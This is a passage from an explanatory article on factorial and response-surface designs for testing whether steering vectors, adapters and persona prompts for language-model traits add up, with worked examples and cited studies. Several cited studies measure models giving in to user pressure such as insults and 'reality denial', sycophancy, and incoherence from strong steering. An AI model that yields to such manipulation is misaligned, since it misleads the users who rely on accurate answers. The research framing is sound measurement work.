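A follow-up fraction resolves the ambiguity by testing the other four cells, which are 10% with no traits, 55% with A and B, 46% with A and C, and 44% with B and C. The new estimate is (46 + 44)/2 − (10 + 55)/2 = 12.5 points, because the interaction between A and B is now subtracted from the main effect of warmth instead of added to it. The average of 17.5 and 12.5 is the main effect, 15 points, and half their difference is the interaction, 2.5 points.

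### Resolution III, IV and V

Box and Hunter graded fractions by resolution, the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. The fraction with I = ABC has resolution III, and the one with I = ABCDE has resolution V.

| Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Pairwise interactions are aliased with | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **III** | pairwise interactions | main effects | A large estimate for a trait may be its own effect or an interaction between two other traits |
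| **IV** | three-way interactions | each other | Main effects are reliable if three-way interactions are negligible. A large pairwise estimate shows that some pair in a known group interacts, but not which |
| **V** | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | Each pairwise estimate belongs to one pair, if three-way interactions are negligible |

Only a resolution V design can show whether two particular traits add up. In a resolution IV design, even an interaction estimate of zero is ambiguous, because two interactions with opposite signs may have cancelled each other out.

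Higher resolution takes more cells. *Blocking of full factorial designs*, a chapter of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, lists the standard fractions. Five factors need 8 cells for resolution III and 16 for resolution V. Ten factors need 16 for resolution III, 32 for resolution IV and 128 for resolution V. Separating all the pairwise interactions among ten traits therefore takes an eighth of the 1,024 cells in the full factorial.

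### A half fraction of five training ingredients

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used the five-factor half fraction to study small language models. The factors are training ingredients, not behavioural traits, so the results don't show whether traits add up. But a fine-tuning experiment with five traits would face the same design problems.

The five ingredients were a gate on the output of the attention layers (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), mixture-of-experts layers (E) and a hybrid design (H). Mixture-of-experts layers send each token through a few small subnetworks. The hybrid replaced six of the eight attention layers with a different memory mechanism. The response was the model's prediction error on held-out text, in nats per token, where lower is better. Sengupta trained each of the 16 selected combinations with two random seeds, for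 32 runs.

| Contrast | Mean (nats) | Aliased with |
|---|---|---|
| **E** | −0.0983 | GMSH |
| **M** | −0.0506 | GSEH |
| **H** | −0.0365 | GMSE |
| **S** | −0.0194 | GMEH |
| **G** | +0.0018 | MSEH |
| **MH** | +0.0122 | GSE |
| **GM** | +0.0116 | SEH |
| **SE** | −0.0111 | GMH |

Each contrast is the difference between the average of eight combinations and the average of the other eight. The table shows all five main effects and the three largest of the ten pairwise contrasts. If there were only noise, all 15 contrasts should fall within a reference margin of ±0.0043 nats about 95% of the time. Six of the pairwise contrasts fell outside it.

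Sengupta concludes that the main gains mostly combine. The largest pairwise contrast, +0.0122 for Muon and the hybrid, stays below the study's practical bound of 0.02 nats even after adding the margin. However, this contrast is half the full interaction. If it comes entirely from Muon and the hybrid, Muon lowers the error by 0.063 nats without the hybrid but only 0.038 with it. Losing about 40% of Muon's benefit would matter to anyone deciding whether to use both.

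The two seeds gave contrasts of +0.0106 and +0.0139, so the effect is real. But the second seed couldn't show whether it belongs to the interaction of M and H, because both seeds used the same 16 combinations. In all 16, that interaction has the same code as the three-way interaction of G, S and E.

The usual defence is that three-way interactions are negligible, and one run outside the fraction offers a test. Sengupta also trained a model with none of the ingredients and found, with the first seed, that adding the gate alone lowered the error by 0.019 nats. If there were no interactions beyond pairs, the effect of the gate alone would equal its main effect minus its four pairwise contrasts. The first seed's values give

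0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007 nats

So the gate alone should have made almost no difference. The prediction and the result differ by about 0.020 nats, roughly four times the standard error of that difference. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that interactions among three or more ingredients are not negligible here, and that part of the +0.0122 may come from G, S and E.

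### Why the first noise estimate was six times too large

With one seed, the regression has 16 coefficients for 16 results, so it fits them exactly and leaves nothing from which to estimate noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most of the true effects are zero. If so, the typical size of the contrasts reflects noise. For the first seed's 15 contrasts, the calculation is:

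1. Take the median size, 0.0094, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. (The factor is 1.5 because the median size of normally distributed noise is about two-thirds of its standard deviation.)
2. Discard contrasts larger than 2.5 times this value, or 0.035. This removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median size of the remaining 12, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0102.

Lenth's method estimates the standard error of a contrast, and here its estimate implies a standard deviation of 0.020 nats between runs. The repeated runs gave 0.0036. The method overestimated the noise more than five times over because many of the 12 remaining contrasts were real effects, so their spread reflected those effects as well as noise.

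The error makes a conclusion of additivity more likely. Only E, M and H stood out from the noise under Lenth's estimate, but S and several interactions also did under the estimate from repeated runs. An experimenter who fine-tunes one model per combination of traits could miss interactions in the same way. Prompt and steering experiments don't need Lenth's method, because the experimenter can estimate the noise directly from the differences between prompts.

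### Repeat the fraction or complete it?

Sengupta could have used the second set of 16 runs to test the 16 omitted combinations. With 32 runs in total, every contrast would still have had the same standard error, which depends on the number of runs and not on how they are divided among the combinations. None of the effects would have been aliased. In the omitted half, the contrast for Muon and the hybrid measures MH minus GSE. A second result of +0.0122 would have meant that the whole effect came from the interaction between Muon and the hybrid, while −0.0122 would have meant that it came from the interaction among the other three ingredients. Testing the omitted half gives up the noise estimate from repeats, but a few extra runs of one combination can supply it. Sengupta, for example, ran the model with only the hybrid five times.

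When the two halves run at different times, something else may change between them, such as the version of the judge. Box and Hunter call the resulting difference in average level a block effect. In the five-trait design, a constant shift between the halves is aliased only with the five-way interaction, so it doesn't bias the estimates that matter.

Larger designs can use a foldover, a second fraction in which some or all of the codes have the opposite sign. For example, testing seven traits in eight cells gives a resolution III design, in which each main effect is aliased with three pairwise interactions. Adding eight cells with all seven codes reversed separates every main effect from every pairwise interaction. Reversing only one trait's code instead separates that trait's main effect and its six pairwise interactions from all the other main effects and pairwise interactions. *Foldover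 Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003) recommends choosing between such plans after the first fraction, based on which effects were significant. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful Foldover Designs*, note that many designs for graded strengths have a foldover built in.

### Switching traits on at random

Running only a fraction of the combinations saves the most when each one takes a lot of compute to set up, as in fine-tuning. With persona prompts or steering vectors, a new combination takes almost no extra compute, and the total depends mainly on the number of answers. The experimenter can then flip a coin for each trait before every answer to decide whether to turn it on.

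This approach comes from biology experiments in which each cell of a culture receives a random mixture of genetic changes, and the experimenter sets only the probability of each change. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) analysed it in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*. They proved that a probability of one half is close to optimal for estimating all interactions up to a chosen order, whatever that order is, assuming that interactions above that order are zero. An experimenter who estimates pairwise interactions must therefore still assume that there are no three-way ones, although random assignment spreads their influence instead of aliasing each one with a particular pair. Random assignment also allows the experimenter to add three-way terms later, if there are enough answers.

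In the running example, detecting a 5-point interaction between two traits takes about 9,500 independent answers across four cells. Testing all 45 pairs of ten traits in separate two-by-two experiments would therefore take about 430,000 answers. Switching the ten traits on at random in a single experiment gives the same power for each pair with about 9,500 to 12,500 answers, before any correction for multiple testing.

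Each estimated interaction is an average over all settings of the other eight traits, and a typical answer has five traits on. A developer who plans to add only two traits to an otherwise unchanged model may therefore see a different interaction. Applying five steering vectors at once may also produce gibberish. Lowering each trait's probability of being on to 0.2 leaves two traits on in an average answer, but each pair then occurs together in only 4% of answers, and estimating its interaction equally well takes about 2.4 times as many answers.

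### Fixing the number of traits, or letting a computer choose

Another way to avoid overloading the model is to include the same number of components every time. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) developed designs of this kind and tried them on 15 instructions for solving school maths problems, such as "Think through this step by step." Every prompt contained three of the instructions, so there were 455 possible prompts, and each design used 21 of them. The designs are meant to use every instruction equally often and every pair equally often. Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 problems with each prompt.

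The analysis assumed no interactions, and 21 prompts would not have been enough to estimate them. A prompt with three instructions contains three pairs, so 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 never occur. Fixing the number of instructions per prompt also makes every effect relative, because adding one instruction means removing another.

The study identified harmful instructions more reliably than helpful ones. Xie and colleagues took the three instructions that each design ranked worst and tested them together on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, accuracy fell by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points from a baseline of about 83%. The three instructions ranked best raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A random choice of 21 prompts did about as well on the new problems as one of the three tuned designs, so this test is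 weak evidence that careful balancing helps.

A computer can also choose the cells, which helps when factors have different numbers of levels. A D-optimal design is the subset of cells that makes the estimates of the regression coefficients as precise as possible overall. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used one to study systems that look up documents before answering. Eight stages with two to five options each gave 30,720 configurations. They planned to run 242, enough to estimate all 28 interactions between stages, but ran only 167 after dropping one slow option and losing 12 configurations to timeouts. With several options per stage, the main effects and those 28 interactions need 232 coefficients, too many to estimate from 167 configurations.

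Levy and colleagues instead compared the gain from a complete system with the sum of the gains from its separate improvements. In document retrieval, the three largest improvements added up to a predicted gain of 47%, but the system that combined them gained 17%. Researchers can make the same comparison for the combination of traits a developer intends to release. This measures how far the whole combination departs from additivity, but doesn't show which traits are responsible.

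### Sparse regression

Sparse regression can consider more interactions than there are cells, provided that only a few of them matter and the experimenter included those few among the candidates. The lasso, the most common version, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients. This penalty sets many small coefficients to exactly zero. Sparse regression can't separate completely aliased effects, so it works better with random combinations than with a standard fraction.

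In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) applied regressions of this kind to prompts for a simple sum, "3+2=". The prompt could include one of seven instructions and any of ten worked examples, half of them wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations on two models, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with fewer. Added together, the separate effects of the components explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. The scores came from the models' probabilities rather than sampled answers, so they had almost no random noise, and most of the remaining quarter must be due to interactions.

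The penalty also pulls the remaining coefficients towards zero, so interactions look smaller than they are. Xie and colleagues corrected this by refitting the selected components without the penalty. Tests on the refitted coefficients still overstate their significance if the same data were used to select the components, so Xie and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression on all 15 components.

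Lauziere and colleagues also used forward selection, which adds terms one at a time and considers an interaction only if the separate effects of its components are already in the model. This rule keeps the search manageable, but it can miss a complete reversal, as in the earlier example where A adds 15 points with B on and subtracts 15 with B off. A's average effect is zero, so A may never enter the model, and then its interaction with B can't either.

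### Screening first, then a full factorial

When there are many traits and probably only a few matter, an experimenter can screen them using a small fraction of the combinations, then run a full factorial on the traits that appear to matter. For ten two-level traits, a resolution IV fraction takes 32 cells. If three traits remain, their full factorial takes eight more, for a total of 40 instead of 1,024. The second stage requires no assumptions about interactions among the remaining traits. But it holds the dropped traits at one level, so its results apply at the other level only if the dropped traits don't interact with the remaining ones.

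The first stage, screening, makes the stronger assumption. NIST describes screening designs as suitable when interactions are an order of magnitude less important than main effects. Screening would discard A in the reversal example, and it also dilutes effects that require several traits at once. If the rate of bad answers rises by 30 points only when two traits are both on, each has a main effect of 15 points. If three traits are required, each main effect is 7.5 points, and with four it is 3.75. Screening is therefore most likely to miss a dangerous combination of several individually harmless traits.

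Keeping borderline traits for the second stage reduces this risk. That stage may not require new combinations, because a fraction often contains a full factorial for any small group of traits. Box and Hunter describe a 32-cell design for 16 factors that includes all eight combinations of any three factors four times. If only three traits matter, the experimenter can estimate all their interactions from the screening data. The experimenter should still confirm these estimates with new answers, as after any search.

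## What do response surfaces add when traits have graded strengths?

A steering vector or an adapter can have any strength, but an on/off experiment tests only one strength per trait, and the result can depend on which one. These invented rates come from two steering vectors, each at strength 0, 1 or 2:

| | B at 0 | B at 1 | B at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A at 0** | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **A at 1** | 30% | 50% | 65% |
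| **A at 2** | 50% | 65% | 70% |

If "on" means strength 1, the four rates are 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, and the traits are exactly additive. If "on" means strength 2, the rates are 10%, 50%, 50% and 70%, and the interaction is −20 points. Both results are correct, but each applies only to the strength tested. Zeng and colleagues, for example, steered pairs of traits only at strength 2.5 each, the top of their range, so their results may not hold for weaker steering of pairs.

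A response surface is a fitted function that predicts the response for every combination of trait strengths in a region. It helps distinguish an interaction between traits from a flattening of each trait's own effect.

### The second-order model

George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced the method in 1951, in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. They wanted to find the settings of a chemical process that gave the best results. The experimenter starts with a small two-level factorial, fits a plane to the results, moves in the direction in which the plane rises fastest, and repeats. Near the optimum, a plane no longer fits, and the experimenter adds squared terms:

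y = b₀ + b_A x_A + b_B x_B + b_AA x_A² + b_BB x_B² + b_AB x_A x_B

Each x is a trait's coded strength, with −1 for low, 0 for the middle and +1 for high. For n traits, the model has 1 + n + n(n + 1)/2 coefficients (*Response surface methodology*, 2012), or 6 for two traits and 10 for three. A two-level experiment can't estimate the squared terms, because x² is 1 at both levels.

The cross-product coefficient, b_AB, is the amount by which the slope of A changes when B rises by one unit. Over a step of s_A in one trait and s_B in the other, the interaction is

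b_AB × s_A × s_B

The squared terms cancel because each involves only one trait. For steps from −1 to +1, the formula gives 4b_AB, as in the regression without squared terms. Under this model, halving both strengths always quarters the interaction. In the table above, halving them removed the interaction completely, so a second-order surface would only approximate those rates.

### A central composite design for two steering vectors

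The most common design for this model is the central composite design, which is a two-level factorial with extra runs in the middle and along the axes. In the running example, suppose steering vectors set both traits, with "off" at strength 0 and "on" at strength 2. The middle strength is 1, and each coded value is the strength minus 1. Each run has 1,000 answers, and all the rates are invented.

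| Type of run | Strength of A | Strength of B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Corner | 2 | 0 | 30% |
| Corner | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Corner | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| Axial | −0.41 | 1 | 15% |
| Axial | 2.41 | 1 | 47% |
| Axial | 1 | −0.41 | 15% |
| Axial | 1 | 2.41 | 47% |
| Centre (five runs) | 1 | 1 | 43%, 44%, 45%, 46%, 47% |

The axial runs are 1.41 units from the centre, the same distance as the corners. This makes the precision of the fitted surface depend only on the distance from the centre, not on the direction. The repeated centre runs measure the noise. Their standard deviation is 1.6 points, about what 1,000 independent answers would produce. Least squares gives

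y = 45 + 11.3x_A + 11.3x_B − 6.9x_A² − 6.9x_B² + 1.25x_A x_B

The cross-product coefficient is (10 − 30 − 30 + 55)/4 = 1.25, so the interaction is again 4 × 1.25 = +5 points. The other nine runs don't affect this estimate or make it more precise. With 1,000 answers per corner, the interaction's standard error is 2.8 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +10.4. An experimenter who mainly cares about the interaction should therefore collect more answers at the corners.

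The extra runs measure the curvature. With B at strength 1, the fitted rate rises by 18 points when A goes from 0 to 1 but by only 4 when A goes from 1 to 2. Detecting curvature takes only a few centre runs added to an ordinary two-by-two experiment, although they can't show which trait causes it. If neither trait's effect were curved, the rate at the centre would match the average of the four corners, 31.25%, but it is almost 14 points higher.

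At the stationary point, the surface is level in every direction. Setting both slopes to zero gives, by symmetry,

11.3 − 13.9x + 1.25x = 0

so x = 0.89, which is a strength of 1.89 for each trait. The fitted rate there is 55%. This is a maximum, because both squared coefficients are negative and 4b_AA b_BB is larger than b_AB². If b_AB² were larger, the point would be a saddle, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. One of Box's early successes was a chemical process that had been stuck at a saddle for years. The engineers had fitted planes, which looked level, and the squared and cross-product terms revealed a direction in which the process could still improve.

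*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, a textbook chapter, stresses that an experimenter has to check the coefficients' standard errors before relying on the surface, because the coefficients determine its shape. In the example, the coefficients of the squared terms have standard errors of 0.6, so the flattening is clear, though the sign of the interaction is uncertain. A stationary point far outside the tested strengths would be unreliable, because it would assume that the parabola continues beyond them.

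### Three traits, and when a full grid is better

For three traits, a central composite design has eight corner runs, six axial runs and several centre runs. Box and Donald Behnken published an alternative in 1960 that avoids the corners. For each pair of traits, a Box-Behnken design includes all four combinations of low and high, with the third trait held at its middle level.

| Design for three traits | Runs | Highest total strength, with levels 0, 1 and 2 |
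|---|---|---|
| **Box-Behnken, 3 centre runs** | 15 | 5 |
| **Central composite, 5 centre runs** | 19 | 6 |
| **Full grid, three levels** | 27 | 6 |
| **Full grid, five levels from 0 to 2** | 125 | 6 |

A Box-Behnken design suits steering because it never applies all three vectors at full strength, where the text is most likely to break down. For the same reason, its predictions for that combination are extrapolations, and it can't estimate a three-way interaction.

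Like fractional designs, these designs are most useful in fine-tuning, for example when "strength" is the amount of training data for each trait. In steering experiments, spreading the same number of answers over more combinations reduces precision only slightly. With two traits, dividing the 13,000 answers of the central composite design over a five-by-five grid from 0 to 2 increases the standard error of the cross-product coefficient by about 11%, but it lets the experimenter check whether a second-order surface fits.

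### How curvature produces a cross-product term

The rates in the first table have a simple explanation. They depend only on the total strength of the two vectors: 10% at a total of 0, 30% at 1, 50% at 2, 65% at 3 and 70% at 4. This would happen if both vectors fed one internal quantity, such as deference to the user, and the response flattened as that quantity grew. In symbols, y = f(x_A + x_B). If f is a parabola with squared coefficient c, then

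c(x_A + x_B)² = cx_A² + cx_B² + 2cx_A x_B

Fitting the second-order model to the nine rates gives coefficients of −2.5 for each squared term and −5 for the cross-product. The cross-product coefficient is twice the squared coefficient, even though neither vector changes how the other works.

In an even simpler case, A and B are two equal halves of one steering vector. If the response flattens as steering strength increases, the two-by-two experiment will show a below-additive interaction between A and B, even though they are the same vector.

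If one trait is more potent than the other, f depends on a weighted sum of the strengths. For a parabola, this means b_AB² = 4b_AA b_BB, and the sign of the cross-product coefficient b_AB depends on the direction of the curve and the signs of the weights. If the traits in the central composite example acted through a single shared quantity, b_AB would be about −13.9, but the fitted value is +1.25. Each trait's effect flattens on its own, and the two effects nearly add.

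*PRISM* (2026) instructed judge models to give more or less weight to two properties of an answer at once. Across 15 pairs of properties, the typical interaction was about a third as large as the typical main effect. The paper notes that the interactions may come from the instructions changing each other's effect on the weights, or from a curved relation between the weights and the score. Four combinations of instructions aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

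### Dose additivity as a test

Pharmacologists have the same problem with drugs that act in the same way. Their solution is dose additivity, also called Loewe additivity after Siegfried Loewe. Instead of adding the effects, it treats one drug as a dilution of the other. Suppose that strength D_A of trait A alone gives a certain response, and so does strength D_B of trait B alone. Under dose additivity, a mixture of strengths d_A and d_B gives that same response whenever

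d_A/D_A + d_B/D_B = 1

On a graph with one trait's strength on each axis, these mixtures form a straight line from D_A to D_B. If the line of equal response bends towards the origin, combining the traits produces that response at a lower total strength than dose additivity predicts, or at a higher one if the line bends away.

A simple test of dose additivity needs only three combinations. The experimenter finds the strengths at which each trait alone gives the same response, then runs the two traits together at half those strengths. In the first table, A at 2 gives 50%, B at 2 gives 50%, and both at 1 give 50%, as dose additivity predicts. In the central composite example, A at 2 and B at 2 each give 30%, but both at 1 give 45%, so the traits don't act as dilutions of each other. If the centre runs had averaged 30%, a single upward-bending curve of response against total strength (10% at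 0, 30% at 2 and 55% at 4) would have explained those runs and all four corners, including the +5-point interaction.

The test can't be used for responses that one trait never reaches alone. On the fitted surface, A without B peaks at about 30%, so no strength of A alone matches the mixture that gives 45%. Dose additivity also tests whether one trait changes how the other works, which is a different question from the one the simple sum in percentage points answers.

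Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a real surface of a similar kind. They pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, in two ways at once: with a steering vector of strength m, and with N example answers in the prompt. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

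log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here α is a fitted parameter that makes each further example count for less. The equation has no product term, so the two interventions add in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four parameters to data from every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the line along which the model is equally likely to follow the persona or not, and the predicted and measured positions of that line had a correlation of 0.97. The line is straight only if the number of examples, N, is converted to N^(1−α), so the scale used to measure strength matters too.

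Two interventions whose effects add in log-odds can still have a large interaction in percentage points. If each adds 3 to a log-odds of −4, the rate rises from 2% to 27% with either one alone and to 88% with both, an interaction of +36 points. A developer who tested each intervention separately would not expect the combined rate to be so high.

This is weaker evidence about how two different traits combine, because the vector and the examples both pushed towards the same persona, as two halves of one vector would. A small interaction could also exist despite a high correlation, and a product term would have measured it.

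### Choosing the range of strengths

A negative steering strength subtracts the vector and usually lowers the trait. The useful range varies between models, so researchers have to find it with a pilot on each one. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles reduced sycophancy most at a strength of 2,000 in a Gemma model, while in a Qwen model some vectors already degraded the answers at 500.

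Negative strengths allow a design with the unsteered model at its centre. In a central composite design for two traits, the four corner runs combine both vectors at strengths of ±1, and the four axial runs use one vector at ±1.41. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles, all eight runs add a vector of the same total length, which removes much of the problem that two interventions push the model harder than one. However, the interaction then compares raising each trait with lowering it, so it doesn't isolate what happens when a developer raises both from their normal levels.

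Too much steering strength makes text incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3, and only 4 passed at strength 5. Trait scores also often peak before the strongest setting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores generally rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Personality traits peaked earlier than traits of style or format, so two traits may need different strength ranges. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) found that scores for each of the Big Five traits peaked and then declined.

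A maximum on a fitted surface may therefore mark the point where the text starts to lose coherence. To check, the experimenter can fit a second surface to the coherence scores and use only the region where the text stays readable with both traits applied. Tuning each vector separately isn't enough, because it can bring each one close to the strength at which it makes the text incoherent on its own, leaving little room to add another. This may be why the text lost coherence when Subbiah and colleagues combined their tuned vectors.

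### Cliffs

A parabola can't fit a sudden change. The three coherence results above are 100%, 20% and 1% at strengths 1, 3 and 5. The parabola through them starts rising at strength 4.6 and predicts that 43% of answers would be coherent at strength 7.

Sudden changes also occur in readable text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the category "mode switch" for cases where the response reverses direction as strength increases while the text stays coherent. An experiment at one strength can't detect this reversal. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a strength at which behaviour flips, a best range, and a strength at which the output collapses. In its Qwen2.5 models, stronger emotion steering also made Chinese words appear, which could abruptly change a judge's scores.

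A trait's average score can rise gradually with the strength applied even if each prompt's score jumps abruptly, because the jumps can happen at different strengths. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt reveals any such jumps. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) found that scores often varied most between prompts when the average was in the middle of the scale. The scores there were nearly bimodal, with some prompts reliably producing the trait and others producing little or none. Because of this variation, combinations with middling averages need more answers than those near the ends of the scale.

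Some responses are closer to linear. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B along five moral dimensions, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in each response curve. The squared terms may therefore be small over a moderate range of strengths.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a more flexible alternative to the second-order model. It assumes that similar strengths give similar responses, rather than that the responses follow a particular equation, and it estimates from the data how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For any combination of strengths, it gives a predicted response and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested combinations. The experimenter estimates an interaction by combining the predictions for the four cells of interest in the usual way. The errors in these predictions are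 correlated, so the interaction's uncertainty must be calculated from their joint distribution. The estimated interaction can be zero at low strengths and large at high ones, but an abrupt jump in the response still violates the assumption of smoothness.

*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process to mix steering vectors for the Big Five, each with a strength between −2 and 2. Each search started with 50 combinations spread over the whole range, then added 350 more, chosen one at a time for the largest expected improvement on a reasoning task. For one coding task, the best mixture had more conscientiousness and less openness, but good mixtures varied between tasks and models. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) also fitted a Gaussian process to the strengths of edits to individual neurons.

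Both studies searched for the best setting and did not estimate interactions. Such a search concentrates its runs near promising mixtures, so it may leave the single-trait combinations poorly measured. Han and colleagues also scored each mixture with a large penalty for every correct answer that became wrong. An interaction on that surface could come from the penalty rather than from how the traits combine. To measure interactions, an experimenter should spread the runs evenly and use the trait response itself as the score.

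### The openness and neuroticism grid

Searches found no study that used a designed experiment to fit a second-order surface to trait strengths. The closest example is a grid in *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. The researchers added the adapters for higher openness and higher neuroticism to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a range of positive and negative scales, and a judge scored both traits for each combination. Negative scales subtracted these adapters instead of adding the ones trained to lower the traits. The two scores could be changed relatively independently, which fits the study's wider finding that adapters combine approximately additively.

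The result contrasts with the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, in which steering openness changed neuroticism more than openness itself. But the models and methods differ, so the contrast doesn't show that adapters generally affect untargeted traits less than steering vectors do.

Independence on this grid mainly means little crosstalk. The researchers could measure the interaction by fitting a surface to each score and reporting its cross-product coefficient, which would show, for example, whether the openness adapter has a weaker effect on openness when neuroticism is high. The judge's scale would complicate the fit because it runs only from −4 to +4 and the unmodified model already scores about 2 for openness, which leaves two points of room above and six below. The openness score may therefore flatten at positive adapter scales, and if the neuroticism adapter also shifts that score,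 the flattening alone could produce a cross-product term.

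## What have persona and prompt experiments found?

Most factorial experiments with prompts cross one trait with something else, such as a role, a task label or pressure from the user, and few cross two traits. Several of the papers report coefficients or cell rates but not the interactions, which readers can calculate from those figures.

### One trait and the rest of the prompt

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how an instruction to please the user combines with pressure from that user. The system instruction, which a developer places before the conversation, told the model either to put accuracy first or to make the user feel agreed with. The user's message included or omitted each of four styles of pressure: orders to obey, insults, approval that depends on the answer, and "reality denial", which tells the model to treat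 the user's account as correct. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 cells. Six models answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000. The two responses were whether the answer was correct and whether the model gave in to a wrong answer that the user suggested. The second is close to the running example.

The regression used log-odds and −1/+1 coding, so the effect of a style is twice its own coefficient plus or minus twice its interaction coefficient. For reality denial, the effects on giving in are:

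| Model | Effect when told to be accurate | Effect when told to please | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +1.28 | −0.87 | −2.15 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | +1.62 | −0.64 | −2.26 |
| **GPT-5** | +5.21 | +4.16 | −1.05 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | +1.18 | +1.33 | +0.14 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | +0.94 | +1.49 | +0.55 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | +1.87 | +1.30 | −0.57 |

Only the first two interactions are statistically significant. The coefficients imply a reversal in both models, although An and colleagues describe the Gemini result as suppression. Reality denial made the models more likely to give in when the developer asked for accuracy, and less likely when the developer asked them to please. It also lowered accuracy in the first case and raised it in the second. An and colleagues suggest that a built-in safeguard may make models less likely to give in under manipulation, but the experiment doesn't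 test this.

The three smaller Qwen3 models look nearly additive in the table, but their factors interact when the response is accuracy. Reality denial lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 to 0.9 under the accuracy instruction and by 1.5 to 1.8 under the instruction to please, and all three interactions are significant. Whether two factors add up can therefore depend on which response the experimenter measures. The regression left out the six interactions between pairs of styles, so it doesn't test whether two kinds of pressure add up, although the 32 cells contain the data to do so.

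The effect of a personality prompt can also depend on the model's role. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 one high Big Five trait or none, one of three roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and one of three expressive styles. Each of the 54 cells had 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese, and a judge scored the traits from 1 to 5. In the dialogues without a set style, the interaction between personality and role explained about 20% of the variation in conscientiousness scores, more than the personality prompt (13%) or the role (17%). For openness, the interaction explained 12%, the prompt 25% and the role 42%. For extraversion, the interaction explained none of the variation. These shares measure the size of an interaction but not its direction. The study did not test interactions between traits,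 because no cell combined two of them.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reran classic psychology experiments on language models. Each prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook material or an invented equivalent. It also gave the model an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona or no persona. These three factors produce 12 cells per experiment, and each reported rate is based on 120 to 160 scored answers. Most of the data come from one model, gpt-oss-120B.

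The largest interaction was in the framing experiment, which offers a choice between a sure option and a gamble. People tend to prefer the sure option when the outcomes are described as gains, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The framing effect is the percentage choosing the sure option under gains minus the percentage choosing it under losses. On the textbook material, the effects were:

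| Persona | Experiment not named | Experiment named | Change from naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | +2.0 | +61.9 | +59.9 |
| **Agreeable** | +1.3 | +56.2 | +54.9 |
| **Disagreeable** | +3.7 | −31.9 | −35.6 |

The interaction between naming and the disagreeable persona is −35.6 − 59.9, or about −96 percentage points, on the textbook material and −108 on the invented material. If the answers are independent, the standard error is at most 11 points, its value when every rate is 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agreeable persona's interaction is −5 points on the textbook material and −27 on the invented material, and the first of these is indistinguishable from zero. Each kind of material used only one scenario. The personas also contain something close to an instruction, since the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". Bose therefore interprets the results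 as effects of two particular sentences, not of agreeableness.

The conformity experiment, which tests whether a model repeats a wrong answer that everyone else has given, included three models. When the experiment was named, the agreeable persona raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2% on the textbook task but only from 0% to 3.8% on the invented one, an interaction of −42 points between persona and material. In gpt-oss-120B, the persona raised conformity from 83.3% to 96.7% on the textbook task and from 39.2% to 85.8% on the invented one, an interaction of +33 points. Part of this difference arises because the textbook rate had little room to rise. The paper doesn't give the agreeable persona's rates when the experiment was not named, so readers can't calculate whether the persona's effect depends on naming the experiment.

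One result supports the advice to use filler sentences in the baseline. When asked to divide points between groups in the textbook version of another named experiment, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. Because opposite personas had nearly the same effect, it may come from having any persona at all, in which case an additive prediction for two traits would count it twice.

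### Gains that don't add up

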